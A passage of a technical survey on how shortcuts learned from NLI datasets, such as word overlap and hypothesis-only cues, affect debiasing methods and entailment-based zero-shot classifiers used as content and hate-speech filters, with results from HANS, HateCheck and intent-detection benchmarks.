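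Mathew reports a smaller loss of accuracy on SNLI, where ELECTRA-small fell from 89.30% with ordinary training to 89.10% with debiased training. Its agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. The method reweights training examples, although Mathew calls it a product of experts. Each example's weight is roughly $1/m^{1.5}$, where $m$ is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label. Examples on which that model is equally confident are therefore discounted equally, whether its guess is right or wrong, although the wrong guesses are the best examples for unlearning a shortcut.

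The fall in agreement is still meaningful. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as the hypothesis-only model is right. Mathew gives two conflicting figures for the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, 57.7% and 45.8%. The first is inconsistent with the reported agreement of 45.00%, because models that are right on 57.7% and 89.1% of examples must agree on at least 46.8% of them. If 45.8% is correct, the reported agreement is about what a perfect model would have. But 45.8% is well below Román Jaimes's result with the same type of model, so Mathew's hypothesis-only model probably missed many of the cues, and the repair could not have targeted those.

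### Adding counterexamples

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) swapped the subject and object of hypotheses from MultiNLI, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They then used the original sentence as the premise of a new pair and the swapped sentence as its hypothesis, and labeled the pair neutral. Some of these labels were wrong, because if a buyer met a seller, the seller presumably also met the buyer.

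Adding 1,215 such pairs, about 0.3% of MultiNLI's size, raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS from 28% to 73%. Its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. As with the other methods, the model did worse on pairs where overlap gives the right answer.

The result also supports the earlier suggestion that BERT already has much of the grammatical knowledge that HANS requires, because examples of one construction improved accuracy on several others. Accuracy rose from 41% to 89% on sentences with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", which doesn't entail "The doctors saw the manager". But it reached only 13% on passive sentences, and it improved much less on the subsequence pairs.

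Román Jaimes countered cues in the hypothesis by keeping the hypothesis and changing the premise. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini edited the premises of SNLI examples that contained the strongest cues, so that "Nobody is" appeared as often with entailment as with contradiction. Two language models then checked each new pair, and the 14,631 pairs that both approved became new training data. A safety filter also keeps its hypothesis fixed while the text it checks changes, but Román Jaimes didn't test the model as a filter.

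The main measure was consistency, the share of cases in which a model labels both the original pair and its edited version correctly. ELECTRA-small's consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Further training on only the original and edited pairs lowered its ordinary SNLI accuracy from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of random SNLI examples, resampled for each pass, kept accuracy at 88.4% with the same consistency.

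The test pairs came from the same procedure and targeted some of the same phrases, so the gain may not extend to other cues. The checking models also had to assume that anything a premise didn't mention was absent from the scene, which suits photo captions better than user messages.

### Finding shortcuts that nobody has named

All of these repairs require someone to know the shortcut. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, avoided this by exploiting models' tendency to learn simple patterns first. They trained a copy of BERT for several passes on a small random sample of MultiNLI and used it in place of the shortcut-only model.

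Using the small-sample model worked about as well on HANS as using a model designed around word overlap. The product of experts scored 68.5% with the small-sample model and 67.9% with the designed one, while reweighting scored 68.6% and 69.2%. But with the product of experts, accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 80.7%, probably because the small-sample model had also learned useful things. Gradually weakening that model's influence during training raised MultiNLI accuracy to 81.9% but lowered the HANS score to 66.8%.

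Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, made their weak model by limiting its size instead of its data. The model, a tiny version of BERT with 4 million parameters, got 67% right on MultiNLI and almost none of the non-entailed HANS pairs. They examined 1,000 training examples that it got confidently wrong. In 43% it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation, and in another 43% entailment for a pair with high word overlap. The model had therefore learned the two best-known shortcuts without being given them in advance. It also often predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained negative words such as "dull" or "boring", a pattern they left for later work.

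With this weak model, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs from 26.7% to 56.4%, but lowered its MultiNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 81.4%. On the hard part of MultiNLI, the score fell slightly, from 77.0% to 76.5%. Adding some ordinary loss to the product's loss gave intermediate results of 41.4% on the non-entailed pairs and 83.3% on MultiNLI.

The weak model must also not be too capable. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones. Its accuracy on MultiNLI was 28%, which is worse than guessing. The weak model solved so many examples properly that the main model learned mostly from the weak model's mistakes.

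Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to search for shortcuts. From 5,000 MultiNLI examples without their labels, it generated patterns, each written as a line of code that checks whether a pair contains it. Ten patterns, mainly forms of overlap and negation, passed statistical tests on two separate parts of the data. A product of experts built on the patterns that each model used raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4% to 63.8% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.0%. People can read the patterns, but the method can't find shortcuts based on topic or style, which are hard to express as a line of code.

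It is encouraging when a method finds known shortcuts without being told about them, but this is weaker evidence that it will find unknown ones. Researchers could build HANS because they had already identified word overlap as a shortcut, and nobody has a comparable test for a pattern they haven't noticed.

### Gains that stay on one test

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compared nine existing methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts in BERT, averaging five training runs for each. All nine raised its HANS score from 62.4% to between 69.7% and 72.5%. But on the broader stress tests, they scored between 61.9% and 63.1%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. Of the nine, product of experts scored lowest on both.

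Their own method did better on both, scoring 75.6% on HANS and 66.5% on the stress tests, and lost only 0.3 points on MultiNLI. It uses a small model's errors to find examples where the shortcuts fail. During training, it blends the main model's internal representation of each easy example with that of a randomly chosen difficult example with the same label. The difficult example contributes at most half of the blend. The method also raised RoBERTa-large's HANS score from 74.7% to 80.1%, so it can also help stronger models.

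Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily a simple classifier could recover the shortcut features from each model's internal representations. Word overlap scored 2.9 after ordinary training and 3.9 after training with the product of experts, where a higher score means easier recovery. The model trained with the product of experts evidently still represents overlap but has learned to use it differently. Further training for another purpose might therefore bring the shortcut back, though they didn't test this.

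Training methods that emphasise examples a shortcut-only model gets wrong also emphasise mislabelled examples, because that model's prediction often differs from the incorrect label. When Korakakis and colleagues corrupted 5% of the training labels, several models trained with these methods did worse than ordinary BERT. However, ordinary BERT fell from 84.9% to 41.8% on MultiNLI, which seems far too large a drop for 5% noise, so the size of these effects is doubtful.

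Ravuru and Srivastava also got disappointing results on ANLI. In all three rounds, BERT and RoBERTa trained with a product of experts scored below the 33% expected from guessing.

The best repair can also differ between NLI and moderation. Ravuru and Srivastava's best method on HANS, a product of experts with extra weighting, was one of the weaker ones on a dataset of toxic comments. Retraining only the final layer worked best there, although it hadn't helped on HANS. On the same comments, they compared a product of experts built on the patterns they had discovered with one built on single-word statistics. The pattern-based version flagged fewer harmless comments that mentioned groups such as women or Muslims, but it missed more of the toxic comments about them.

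## What the shortcuts become when the hypothesis is fixed

An entailment filter compares every message with the same hypothesis, whereas in an NLI dataset the hypothesis changes from pair to pair. A shortcut that depends only on the hypothesis therefore has the same effect on every message, while one that depends on the message's text can still raise some messages' scores and lower others.

### Three parts of the margin

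Write $p$ for the text, $h$ for the hypothesis and $m(p,h)$ for the margin. The margin splits into three parts:

$$m(p,h)=f(h)+g(p)+k(p,h)$$

Here $f(h)$ is how much the hypothesis shifts the margin regardless of the text, $g(p)$ is how much the text shifts it regardless of the hypothesis, and $k(p,h)$ is the part that depends on the combination. Sound inference and word overlap both belong in $k$, because each depends on both the text and the hypothesis. A cue such as "nobody" in the hypothesis belongs in $f$.

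Given a collection of texts and a collection of hypotheses, $f(h)$ is the average margin for $h$ over all the texts, $g(p)$ is the average margin for $p$ over all the hypotheses minus the overall average, and $k$ is the rest of the margin.

This is an idealisation, since a neural network doesn't calculate three numbers and add them, and the values change with the collections. The effect of hypothesis cues may also vary with the text. If models rely on them mainly when the premise is irrelevant, as seemed likely earlier, part of their effect belongs in $k$. The wording of a rule that sounds like an entailed hypothesis would then raise the scores of unrelated messages more than those of relevant ones, making the two harder to separate.

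With those reservations, $f(h)$ moves all the margins in a filter with one rule by the same amount, because it is the same for every text. The table shows the scores for three texts if the wording of the rule gives $f=-0.8$.

| $g+k$ | Score if $f=0$ | Score if $f=-0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The score of the middle text falls from 0.62 to 0.43, so it now passes a filter with a threshold of 0.5. If the text is harmful, the filter misses it because of the bias. But the order of the texts is unchanged, and lowering the threshold to 0.31 would restore every original decision. Hypothesis-only bias can put the threshold in the wrong place, but it can't change how a filter ranks texts.

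### When the bias of the hypothesis matters

An operator needs labelled messages to notice that the threshold is wrong and correct it. Without them, the usual default of 0.5 is likely to stay in place. If a filter has several rules, a single threshold can't suit them all, because each rule has its own $f(h)$.

The bias also matters when labels compete. Suppose the raw entailment score splits in the same way as the margin, with a subscript $E$ for its parts. The difference between labels $a$ and $b$ is then

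$$E_a-E_b=f_E(a)-f_E(b)+k_E(p,a)-k_E(p,b)$$

The text's own part, $g_E(p)$, cancels out, but the biases of the two hypotheses remain. With a single rule, by contrast, $g$ affects the order of the texts and $f$ does not.

Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, may have found such a bias when classifying film reviews. They used "The movie is great" and "The movie is terrible" as competing hypotheses, and all three of their entailment models tended to label negative reviews as positive. They then tried other wordings. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the columns show which dataset each model was trained on.

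| Competing hypotheses | RTE | MultiNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movie is great / terrible | 52.5 | 67.5 | 71.7 |
| The movie is good / bad | 52.6 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| The person feels good / bad | 63.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 |

Ma and colleagues suggest that the errors arose because "great" is much more frequent than "terrible" in all three datasets. But frequency alone wouldn't favour entailment. How often each word appears in entailed hypotheses would be more relevant, and they don't report this. New wording also changes $k$, so the table doesn't isolate the bias. Effects of this size also occur outside film reviews. *Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning* (2024) reports differences of about 20 points in average F1 from changing the verb in the hypothesis.

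Negated hypotheses are likely to have an especially large bias, because negation is the strongest cue for contradiction in MultiNLI. Suppose "This text is about dogs" competes with "This text is not about dogs", and the text is about tax law. Without bias, the entailment scores might be −2.0 and −0.5, and the negated label would win with 0.82. If the word "not" lowers the negated label's score by 2.0, "dogs" wins with 0.62. A single negated rule, such as "The customer has not given consent", would score too low on every message.

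*BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compares 38 models on 22 classification datasets, and one of its results looks like an extreme case of this. The task was to decide whether comments by Wikipedia editors contained threats, and each comment was given the label with the higher entailment score. Facebook's bart-large-mnli got 8% right. Its average recall over the two classes was 52%, as one would expect if about 4% of the comments were threats and the model labelled nearly every comment a threat. The benchmark's class names include pairs like "toxic" and "non-toxic", so the competing hypothesis here was probably negated.

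But NLI artifacts can't be the whole explanation, because two embedding models did just as badly on the same task, scoring 9% and 11%. Embedding models turn the text and the label into separate lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. The simplest explanation that covers both kinds of model is that a model that mainly matches subject matter barely distinguishes "a threat" from "not a threat". Mistral-Nemo, a language model with 12 billion parameters, scored 96%.

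### Cues that vary with the text

Word overlap is a more serious problem than hypothesis-only bias because its effect changes from message to message. In an invented example, the rule is "This text contains a threat". The message "The threat of rain has passed" shares a key word with the rule, while "I know which school your daughter goes to" shares none. If their margins without the shortcut were −0.5 and 0.3, a threshold between those values would separate them correctly. But if the shared word adds 1.2, the rain message rises to 0.7, and no threshold can flag the real threat without also flagging the rain message.

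Few messages contain the words "this text contains", so complete overlap with the hypothesis will be rare in a filter. The danger is partial overlap, where a message shares only the one or two words that name the banned subject. A model's HANS score is only indirect evidence of how it handles partial overlap.

Cues in the text alone, captured by $g(p)$, also still affect the score. The premise-only classifier for WANLI showed that such cues exist in at least one dataset, and models may also treat a negation in the premise as a sign of contradiction. A filter could then score "You will not leave here alive" lower as a threat than "You will die here".

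While sorting requests to a voice assistant, Ma and colleagues gave their FEVER model the request "rate current essay a zero" and the fixed hypothesis "I want to rate a book". The probability of entailment was 0.14. It rose to 0.63 when they replaced "zero" with "one", and to 0.76 with "five", although the number doesn't affect whether the user wants to rate a book. In FEVER, 407 pairs that contain "zero" are labeled "refutes" and 122 are labeled "supports", so the model probably learned the cue from its training data. This is close to direct evidence of inheritance, because only one word of the request changed and the error matches a pattern in the dataset. However, it is a single example, and Ma and colleagues say that the model's predictions may not rely mainly on such patterns.

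Their count includes the word whether it appears in the premise or the hypothesis. If a model learns a cue from hypotheses and then reacts to the same word in a premise, fixing the hypothesis no longer makes the cue harmless, because the word can still appear in the text being filtered. Whether "nobody" or "never" in a message affects a filter this way is an open question.

Other errors are harder to attribute. All three entailment models classified "book a bakery for lebanese on january 11th 2032" as a request to rate a book. Ma and colleagues list this among the errors that lexical cues may explain, and "book" is an obvious candidate. But the correct hypothesis, "I want to book a restaurant", also contains "book", and in the right position, so counting shared words wouldn't lead to the wrong answer. The models may have rejected the correct hypothesis because a bakery isn't a restaurant.

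### Texts that have nothing to do with the rule

When a message is unrelated to the rule and the correct label is neutral, standard training doesn't determine the margin. For a neutral pair, training minimises $-\log p_N$, where $p_N$ is the probability of neutral. Two possible outcomes for the same pair illustrate this.

| Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Training loss | Margin | Filter's score |
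|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.988 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.002 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.012 | −1.6 | 0.17 |

The loss is the same in both rows, so training on this pair doesn't favor either outcome. It also does little to change either one, because it lowers each wrong label's raw score in proportion to that label's probability, which is already 1% or less. But a filter that drops the neutral score blocks the text in the top row and passes the text in the bottom row. Small accidental differences, such as a shared word or the bias of the hypothesis, may decide whether the filter blocks a text.

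How often this happens has to be measured. A model also learns from entailed and contradictory pairs, which may lead it to give unrelated texts a sensible negative margin. It also helps if the rule describes what a text contains or does, because an unrelated message can then reasonably be labeled a contradiction, as in the CrossingGuard example.

Keeping the neutral score avoids the problem. For models with three labels, Aarab gives the formula

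$$s=E-\log\left(e^{N}+e^{C}\right)$$

which compares entailment with the other two labels together. In the table's two cases, the corresponding probabilities are 0.010 and 0.002, both far below any reasonable threshold.

This has a drawback, which another of Ma and colleagues' examples illustrates. A user asked for a reservation "somewhere nearby for a party of 4". Their MultiNLI model, which merged neutral with contradiction, gave "I want to book a restaurant" a probability of only 0.012. Changing "restaurant" to "place" raised it to 0.918. The low score is defensible as an inference, since the request never mentions a restaurant or food, but it is wrong as a classification because the user almost certainly wanted a table. The error comes from applying the standard of entailment strictly, not from a shortcut, and a safety filter that does the same will miss messages whose meaning is obvious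 but unstated.

### Comparison with a model that had no NLI training

Ma and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much NLI training contributes to classification. They compared Yin and colleagues' three BERT models, and MultiNLI models of their own, with BERT without any NLI training. BERT could do the task without NLI training because its original training included next-sentence prediction, which means judging whether one passage follows another in a document. They gave it the text and the label's sentence and had it judge whether the sentence could come next. They also tried putting the label's sentence first.

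They used Yin and colleagues' three tasks, whose topic questions came from Yahoo, and added tasks on the topics of news articles, sentiment in film reviews and requests to the Snips voice assistant. Scores for emotion and situation are F1, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Yahoo topics | News topics | Sentiment | User intents | Emotion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
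| Always the most common label | 10.0 | 25.0 | 50.9 | 17.7 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| Similarity of word vectors | 35.7 | 44.1 | 53.7 | 63.6 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| RTE | 43.8 | 56.7 | 52.5 | 56.4 | 12.6 | 37.2 |
| FEVER | 40.1 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| MultiNLI, best overall run | 49.1 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 77.6 | 19.9 | 14.5 |
| No NLI training, text first | 50.6 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 73.4 | 16.5 | 25.8 |
| No NLI training, label first | 53.1 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 16.1 | 19.9 |

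With the label first, untuned BERT matched or beat every entailment model on the first four tasks. On user intents it got 81.3%, compared with 77.6% for the MultiNLI model, but with the text first it got only 73.4%. Ma and colleagues think the label-first order works better because "I want to play music", followed by the actual request, reads more naturally than the reverse. The lead on sentiment also depends on wording. With "The person feels good" and "The person feels bad", untuned BERT fell to 69.3%, while the FEVER model rose to 82.9%.

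The best entailment models did better than untuned BERT on emotions and situations. Both tasks include a "none" label for texts where nothing applies, and untuned BERT was poor at using it. Untuned BERT and the FEVER model each assigned between six and eight labels to the average text, whereas the RTE and MultiNLI models assigned about one, which is close to the correct number. The four tasks on which untuned BERT did well all involve choosing the best of several labels, but a filter with one rule has to decide whether the label applies at all. NLI training seems to help more with that decision, because entailment is a stricter condition than being a plausible next sentence.

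Ma and colleagues also shuffled the words of each input. The MultiNLI model's accuracy rose by 1.6 points on Yahoo topics and 2.7 on news, and fell by 6.4 on sentiment. They conclude that the models may rely on shallow lexical patterns. For topics this is weak evidence of a fault, because a person could recognise a shuffled article about football too. But although accuracy on Yahoo changed little, the model gave the same answer before and after shuffling for only 55% of the texts. The small drop on sentiment is more worrying, because word order can change the sentiment, as in "not good, just long" and "not just long, good".

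### Unstable runs and the effect of debiasing

Accuracy on MultiNLI was a poor guide to accuracy in classification. Ma and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI five times, varying the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the random starting point. All five runs scored between 90.0% and 90.8% on MultiNLI with neutral and contradiction merged, but their accuracy on Yahoo topics ranged from 26.9% to 50.2%. HANS scores also vary between near-identical runs, although these five runs differed in their training settings as well as their random starting points.

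Results varied less between runs when the researchers used accuracy on some topics to decide when to stop training, then tested on the remaining topics. The standard deviation fell from 10.5 to 2.7 points on Yahoo and from 11.0 to 3.8 on news. Ma and colleagues consider the need for labelled data a drawback, but the result is also mildly encouraging, because labelled examples of some topics helped to select a model for others.

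They then tried three of the debiasing methods described earlier: counterexamples with subject and object swapped, reweighting, and the product of experts. The table combines their results with those of the five ordinary runs.

| MultiNLI training | HANS | Yahoo topics | News topics | Sentiment | User intents | Emotion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, mean of five runs | – | 39.0 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 74.1 | 18.1 | 16.2 |
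| Ordinary, best overall run | 53.0 | 49.1 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 77.6 | 19.9 | 14.5 |
| Counterexamples | 67.3 | 47.3 | 74.3 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Reweighting | 64.5 | 43.4 | 71.7 | 68.6 | 71.6 | 21.8 | 23.5 |
| Product of experts | 65.4 | 48.5 | 75.6 | 69.8 | 72.7 | 23.0 | 22.3 |

All three methods raised the HANS score, but they did not generally improve classification over the best ordinary run. Accuracy fell on both topic tasks and on user intents, but rose on sentiment. Ma and colleagues conclude that more robust NLI methods might not help.

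That comparison puts the debiased models at a disadvantage, because it sets the best of several ordinary runs against a single figure for each debiased model. Against the mean of the five ordinary runs, the debiased models score higher in 14 of the 18 comparisons and tie in one. Runs vary by more than 20 points, however, so neither comparison shows whether removing the overlap shortcut improves classification.

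The comparison with untuned BERT has a similar limit. BERT without NLI training can't have learned anything from NLI artifacts, so its good results show that NLI training adds little on some tasks, but not that artifacts cause the entailment models' errors. Showing that would require errors that appear only after NLI training and match a pattern in the dataset, and the "zero" example is the only clear case in the paper.

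### Detecting what users want

The 81.3% on user intents is less impressive than it looks, because Snips requests are easy to sort into the dataset's seven intents, such as playing music and asking about the weather. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and 32 scored above 80% on Snips. One of these, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% on Snips but averaged only 20.8% over all the groups of datasets. On requests from users of a fantasy cricket service, with 53 possible intents, the best model scored 53.7%. A four-point difference on Snips is therefore weak evidence that one method identifies users' intents better than another.

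The benefit of NLI training is clearer when some labelled examples are available. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes a system from Salesforce that replaces the fixed hypothesis with stored examples of users' messages.

1. Train RoBERTa on SNLI, MultiNLI and a small third dataset to distinguish entailment from non-entailment.
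2. Collect five or ten example messages for each intent, and train the model further on pairs of them. A pair is positive if both messages have the same intent.
3. Compare each new message with every stored example, and choose the intent of the best match.
4. If the best match scores below a threshold, treat the message as out of scope, meaning that it fits none of the intents.

Fifteen intents with five examples each give 300 positive pairs and 5,250 negative ones, so even a few messages provide a reasonable amount of training data. The table shows the percentage of in-scope messages sorted correctly, with and without the NLI training in step 1.

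| Subject | 5 examples, without NLI | 5 examples, with NLI | 10 examples, without NLI | 10 examples, with NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 83.4 | 88.6 | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| Credit cards | 84.6 | 90.5 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| Work | 83.2 | 89.9 | 92.6 | 95.0 |
| Travel | 87.8 | 91.8 | 96.4 | 96.0 |

NLI training added four to seven points with five examples per intent, but almost nothing on two of the four subjects with ten. It still helped the system recognise out-of-scope messages, which is the part of the task most like what a filter does. For travel with ten examples, the share of out-of-scope messages the system caught rose from 84.8% to 93.3%.

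These results don't carry over directly to an entailment filter. The Salesforce model was trained on the intents it had to recognise, which could have removed any NLI shortcut that didn't work there. The researchers considered this training necessary, partly because sharing an intent isn't the same as entailment. They also used 100 labelled out-of-scope messages to choose the threshold.

### Newer encoders

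Aarab's benchmark at first appears to overturn the 2021 result. It compares the average F1 scores (out of 100) of three large encoders before and after training on a mixture of MultiNLI, ANLI, WANLI and two other datasets.

| Encoder | Intents, untuned | Intents, after NLI | All 22 datasets, untuned | All 22 datasets, after NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 15 | 35 | 30 | 53 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 16 | 48 | 27 | 59 |
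| ModernBERT-large | 14 | 40 | 27 | 55 |

The untuned models did so badly partly because Aarab encoded the text and the label separately and compared the results, instead of using next-sentence prediction. On short film reviews, untuned BERT-large got 52% right, which is no better than guessing. Ma and colleagues used next-sentence prediction with a smaller BERT and got 79.7% on a similar dataset. DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT were never trained on next-sentence prediction, so nobody can repeat the 2021 comparison on them exactly. These encoders need some further training, and NLI is one of several options.

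Alternatives to entailment models now do at least as well at zero-shot classification. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) trained ModernBERT-large to follow instructions by filling in a missing word, and the model had the best average among the zero-shot methods tested. In Aarab's benchmark, the embedding model gte-large-en-v1.5 averaged 62, compared with 60 for the best entailment model. On intents, it scored 59, compared with 48. Schopf, Braun and Matthes (2022), in *Evaluating Unsupervised Text Classification*, had already found that embeddings beat entailment models on three of four topic datasets. An embedding model encodes the text and the label separately, so it can't check whether one follows from the other. Its success suggests that these benchmarks mostly reward matching a text to a subject, and that a high score is poor evidence that an entailment model is drawing inferences.

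One of Aarab's intent datasets is closer to a filter's work because models must judge whether the writer of a social media post meant to offend. DeBERTa-v3-large scored 45 without NLI training and 66 with it. The best model overall scored 74. It was an 8-billion-parameter reranker from Alibaba, a type of model that judges how relevant a document is to a query. NLI training thus helped DeBERTa judge intentions, though a score of 66 with two possible answers still means many errors.

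The instability that Ma and colleagues found has had less attention. Aarab reports that entailment models with better NLI scores also classify better, but he compares different encoders and training sets and averages three runs of each, so the spread between runs of the same model could still be large. Park and Lee (2022) proposed a remedy in *LIME*. They had bart-large-mnli label a collection of unlabelled texts, discarded the labels with less than 50% confidence, and trained a new BERT classifier on the rest. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 87.2% on news topics and from 94.8% to 95.2% on restaurant reviews. They present this as a solution to the robustness problem, but they used only one entailment model, so they didn't test whether the method improves results when the entailment model comes from a bad run. The method is also unlikely to remove a shortcut that causes the same error with high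 confidence every time, because the new classifier would learn that error from its training labels.

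## Errors of entailment models on hate speech

Some of the most detailed tests of entailment models as safety filters concern hate speech. They break the errors down by type of text, so readers can compare them with the shortcuts that models learn from NLI data.

### The HateCheck tests

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) define hate speech in *HateCheck* as abuse aimed at a protected group, such as Muslims or disabled people, or at someone for belonging to one. They interviewed 21 people whose organisations deal with online hate, then wrote 29 sets of short English texts, each testing one ability of a hate speech detector. Eighteen sets contain hateful texts, such as threats, slurs and hateful remarks with altered spelling. The other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word. Five people labelled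 each text. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the text and any others made from the same template, which left 3,728 texts.

Of the texts in HateCheck, 68.8% are hateful, so a program that always answered "hateful" would have 68.8% accuracy. HateCheck also can't measure how many false alarms a filter would raise in ordinary use, because its harmless texts resemble hate speech more closely than most harmless messages do.

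### Twenty-eight wordings of one rule

In *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher and Schneider (2022) tested bart-large-mnli, the default model in Guardrails AI's filters, on HateCheck without training it on hate speech. They scored each text by its margin, with the usual threshold of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 28 wordings they tried.

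| Hypothesis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| That contains hate speech. | 79.4 |
| This text is hateful. | 78.7 |
| That text is hateful. | 77.2 |
| This text is hate speech. | 69.5 |
| This example is hate speech. | 67.2 |
| That is hateful. | 66.6 |

Three of the 28 wordings did worse than always answering "hateful", though an operator would probably consider them all interchangeable. One of the three, "This example is hate speech", follows the template in the sample code on Facebook's model card. Hypotheses with "contains" averaged 78.2% and those with "is" 73.9%, but a rule that covers all the results is hard to find. Removing "text" lowered the score of "That text is hateful" by more than ten points but slightly raised that of "That text contains hate speech".

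Some of these differences may come only from the fixed threshold, but Goldzycher and Schneider don't report results at other thresholds.

The best wording beat Perspective, Google's moderation service, which scored 76.6% when Röttger and colleagues tested it in December 2020. Goldzycher and Schneider call this remarkable for a model that had seen no examples of the task, though they expect a newer version of Perspective to do better. The lead is also uncertain because they chose the wording on the same texts they used for the comparison, and the average wording scored 75.1%, below Perspective.

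The entailment model's lead over Perspective also depends on the large share of hateful texts in HateCheck. The sizes of HateCheck's groups imply that the entailment model got about 96% of the hateful texts right but only 42% of the harmless ones. Perspective got 89.5% and 48.2%. If hateful and harmless texts were equally common, both systems would score about 69%.

### Errors by group

The table compares the entailment model, using its best wording, with three classifiers Röttger and colleagues tested. Two are BERT models they trained on about 25,000 and 100,000 labelled tweets respectively, and the third is Perspective. The scores are percentages of correct answers. In the first four rows the correct answer is "hateful", and in the rest it is "not hateful".

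| Group of texts | Entailment model | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | 100.0 | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 |
| Implicit derogation | 89.3 | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 |
| Hateful use of slurs | 85.4 | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 |
| Negated positive statements | 100.0 | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 |
| Negated hateful statements | 33.1 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Denouncements that quote hate | 0.0 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
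| Denouncements that refer to hate | 0.0 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 33.3 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Harmless profanity | 43.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Abuse of objects | 63.1 | 87.7 | 84.6 | 95.4 |
| Abuse of individuals | 7.7 | 27.7 | 55.4 | 84.6 |
| Abuse of unprotected groups | 11.3 | 35.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 |
| Neutral statements about protected groups | 96.0 | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Positive statements about protected groups | 97.4 | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |

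The entailment model rarely missed hate speech, but it flagged every text that denounced hate speech. This is a serious fault in a moderation tool because it silences people who object to abuse. The model almost never flagged a text just for mentioning a protected group, whereas the BERT model trained on the smaller collection of tweets flagged nearly four fifths of such texts, including compliments.

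### What could explain the errors

The overlap heuristic, taken literally, can't explain these errors, because the texts seldom share any word except "hate" with the hypothesis "That contains hate speech". "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting" shares no words with the hypothesis, and the model flagged every text of this kind.

A looser version fits better, namely that the model may match a phrase in the text to the idea of hate speech and ignore the grammar around the phrase. "No Muslim deserves to die" contains a hateful statement if the model ignores "No", and so does a denouncement if the model ignores who is being criticised. Models make a similar error on HANS when they conclude from "If the actor slept" that the actor slept. Judging by the group sizes, negated hateful statements and the two kinds of denouncement account for about 400 of the model's 670 false alarms.

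However, the classifiers without NLI training also do badly on these groups. The entailment model got only 33.1% of negated hateful statements right, but Perspective got 3.8%. If MultiNLI had caused this error, the entailment model would probably do worse than the others. The BERT models may have learned a similar shortcut from the tweets they were trained on, since hateful phrases presumably appear far more often in hateful tweets than in tweets that reject those phrases.

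The errors on denouncements that quote hate speech have a simpler explanation. These texts literally contain hate speech, so the model's answer is arguably correct and the problem is the wording of the hypothesis. This explanation is weaker for denouncements without quotations. Goldzycher and Schneider report errors by group only for the "contains" wording, so it isn't clear whether "This text is hateful" would have led to fewer errors on denouncements.

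The errors on abuse of individuals and unprotected groups probably have more to do with definitions. HateCheck counts "Artists are parasites to our society" as harmless because artists aren't a protected group. The hypothesis "That contains hate speech" doesn't mention protected groups, and many people would use the term more loosely. The BERT models had an advantage because their training examples reflected what the annotators counted as hate speech. The missing definition is a less convincing explanation for the errors on abuse of objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The model flagged more than a third of these texts, so it may partly be treating strong dislike as hate.

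Recent work on large language models is mixed on how much a definition helps. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that models label some texts differently depending on the definition in the prompt, for instance when one definition includes implicit hate and another lists exceptions. But in *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025), adding definitions of harm to GPT-4o-mini's prompt for classifying YouTube videos raised accuracy by at most 0.37 points. The two findings are compatible, because a new definition can change many answers without making more of them correct. A large language model has also already learned a good deal about moderation policies, which a model trained on MultiNLI probably hasn't.

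Reclaimed slurs are difficult for all four systems. Whether a slur is hateful can depend on who is speaking, which a short text may not reveal. Models can also easily learn to associate slurs with hate from ordinary text, without any NLI dataset.

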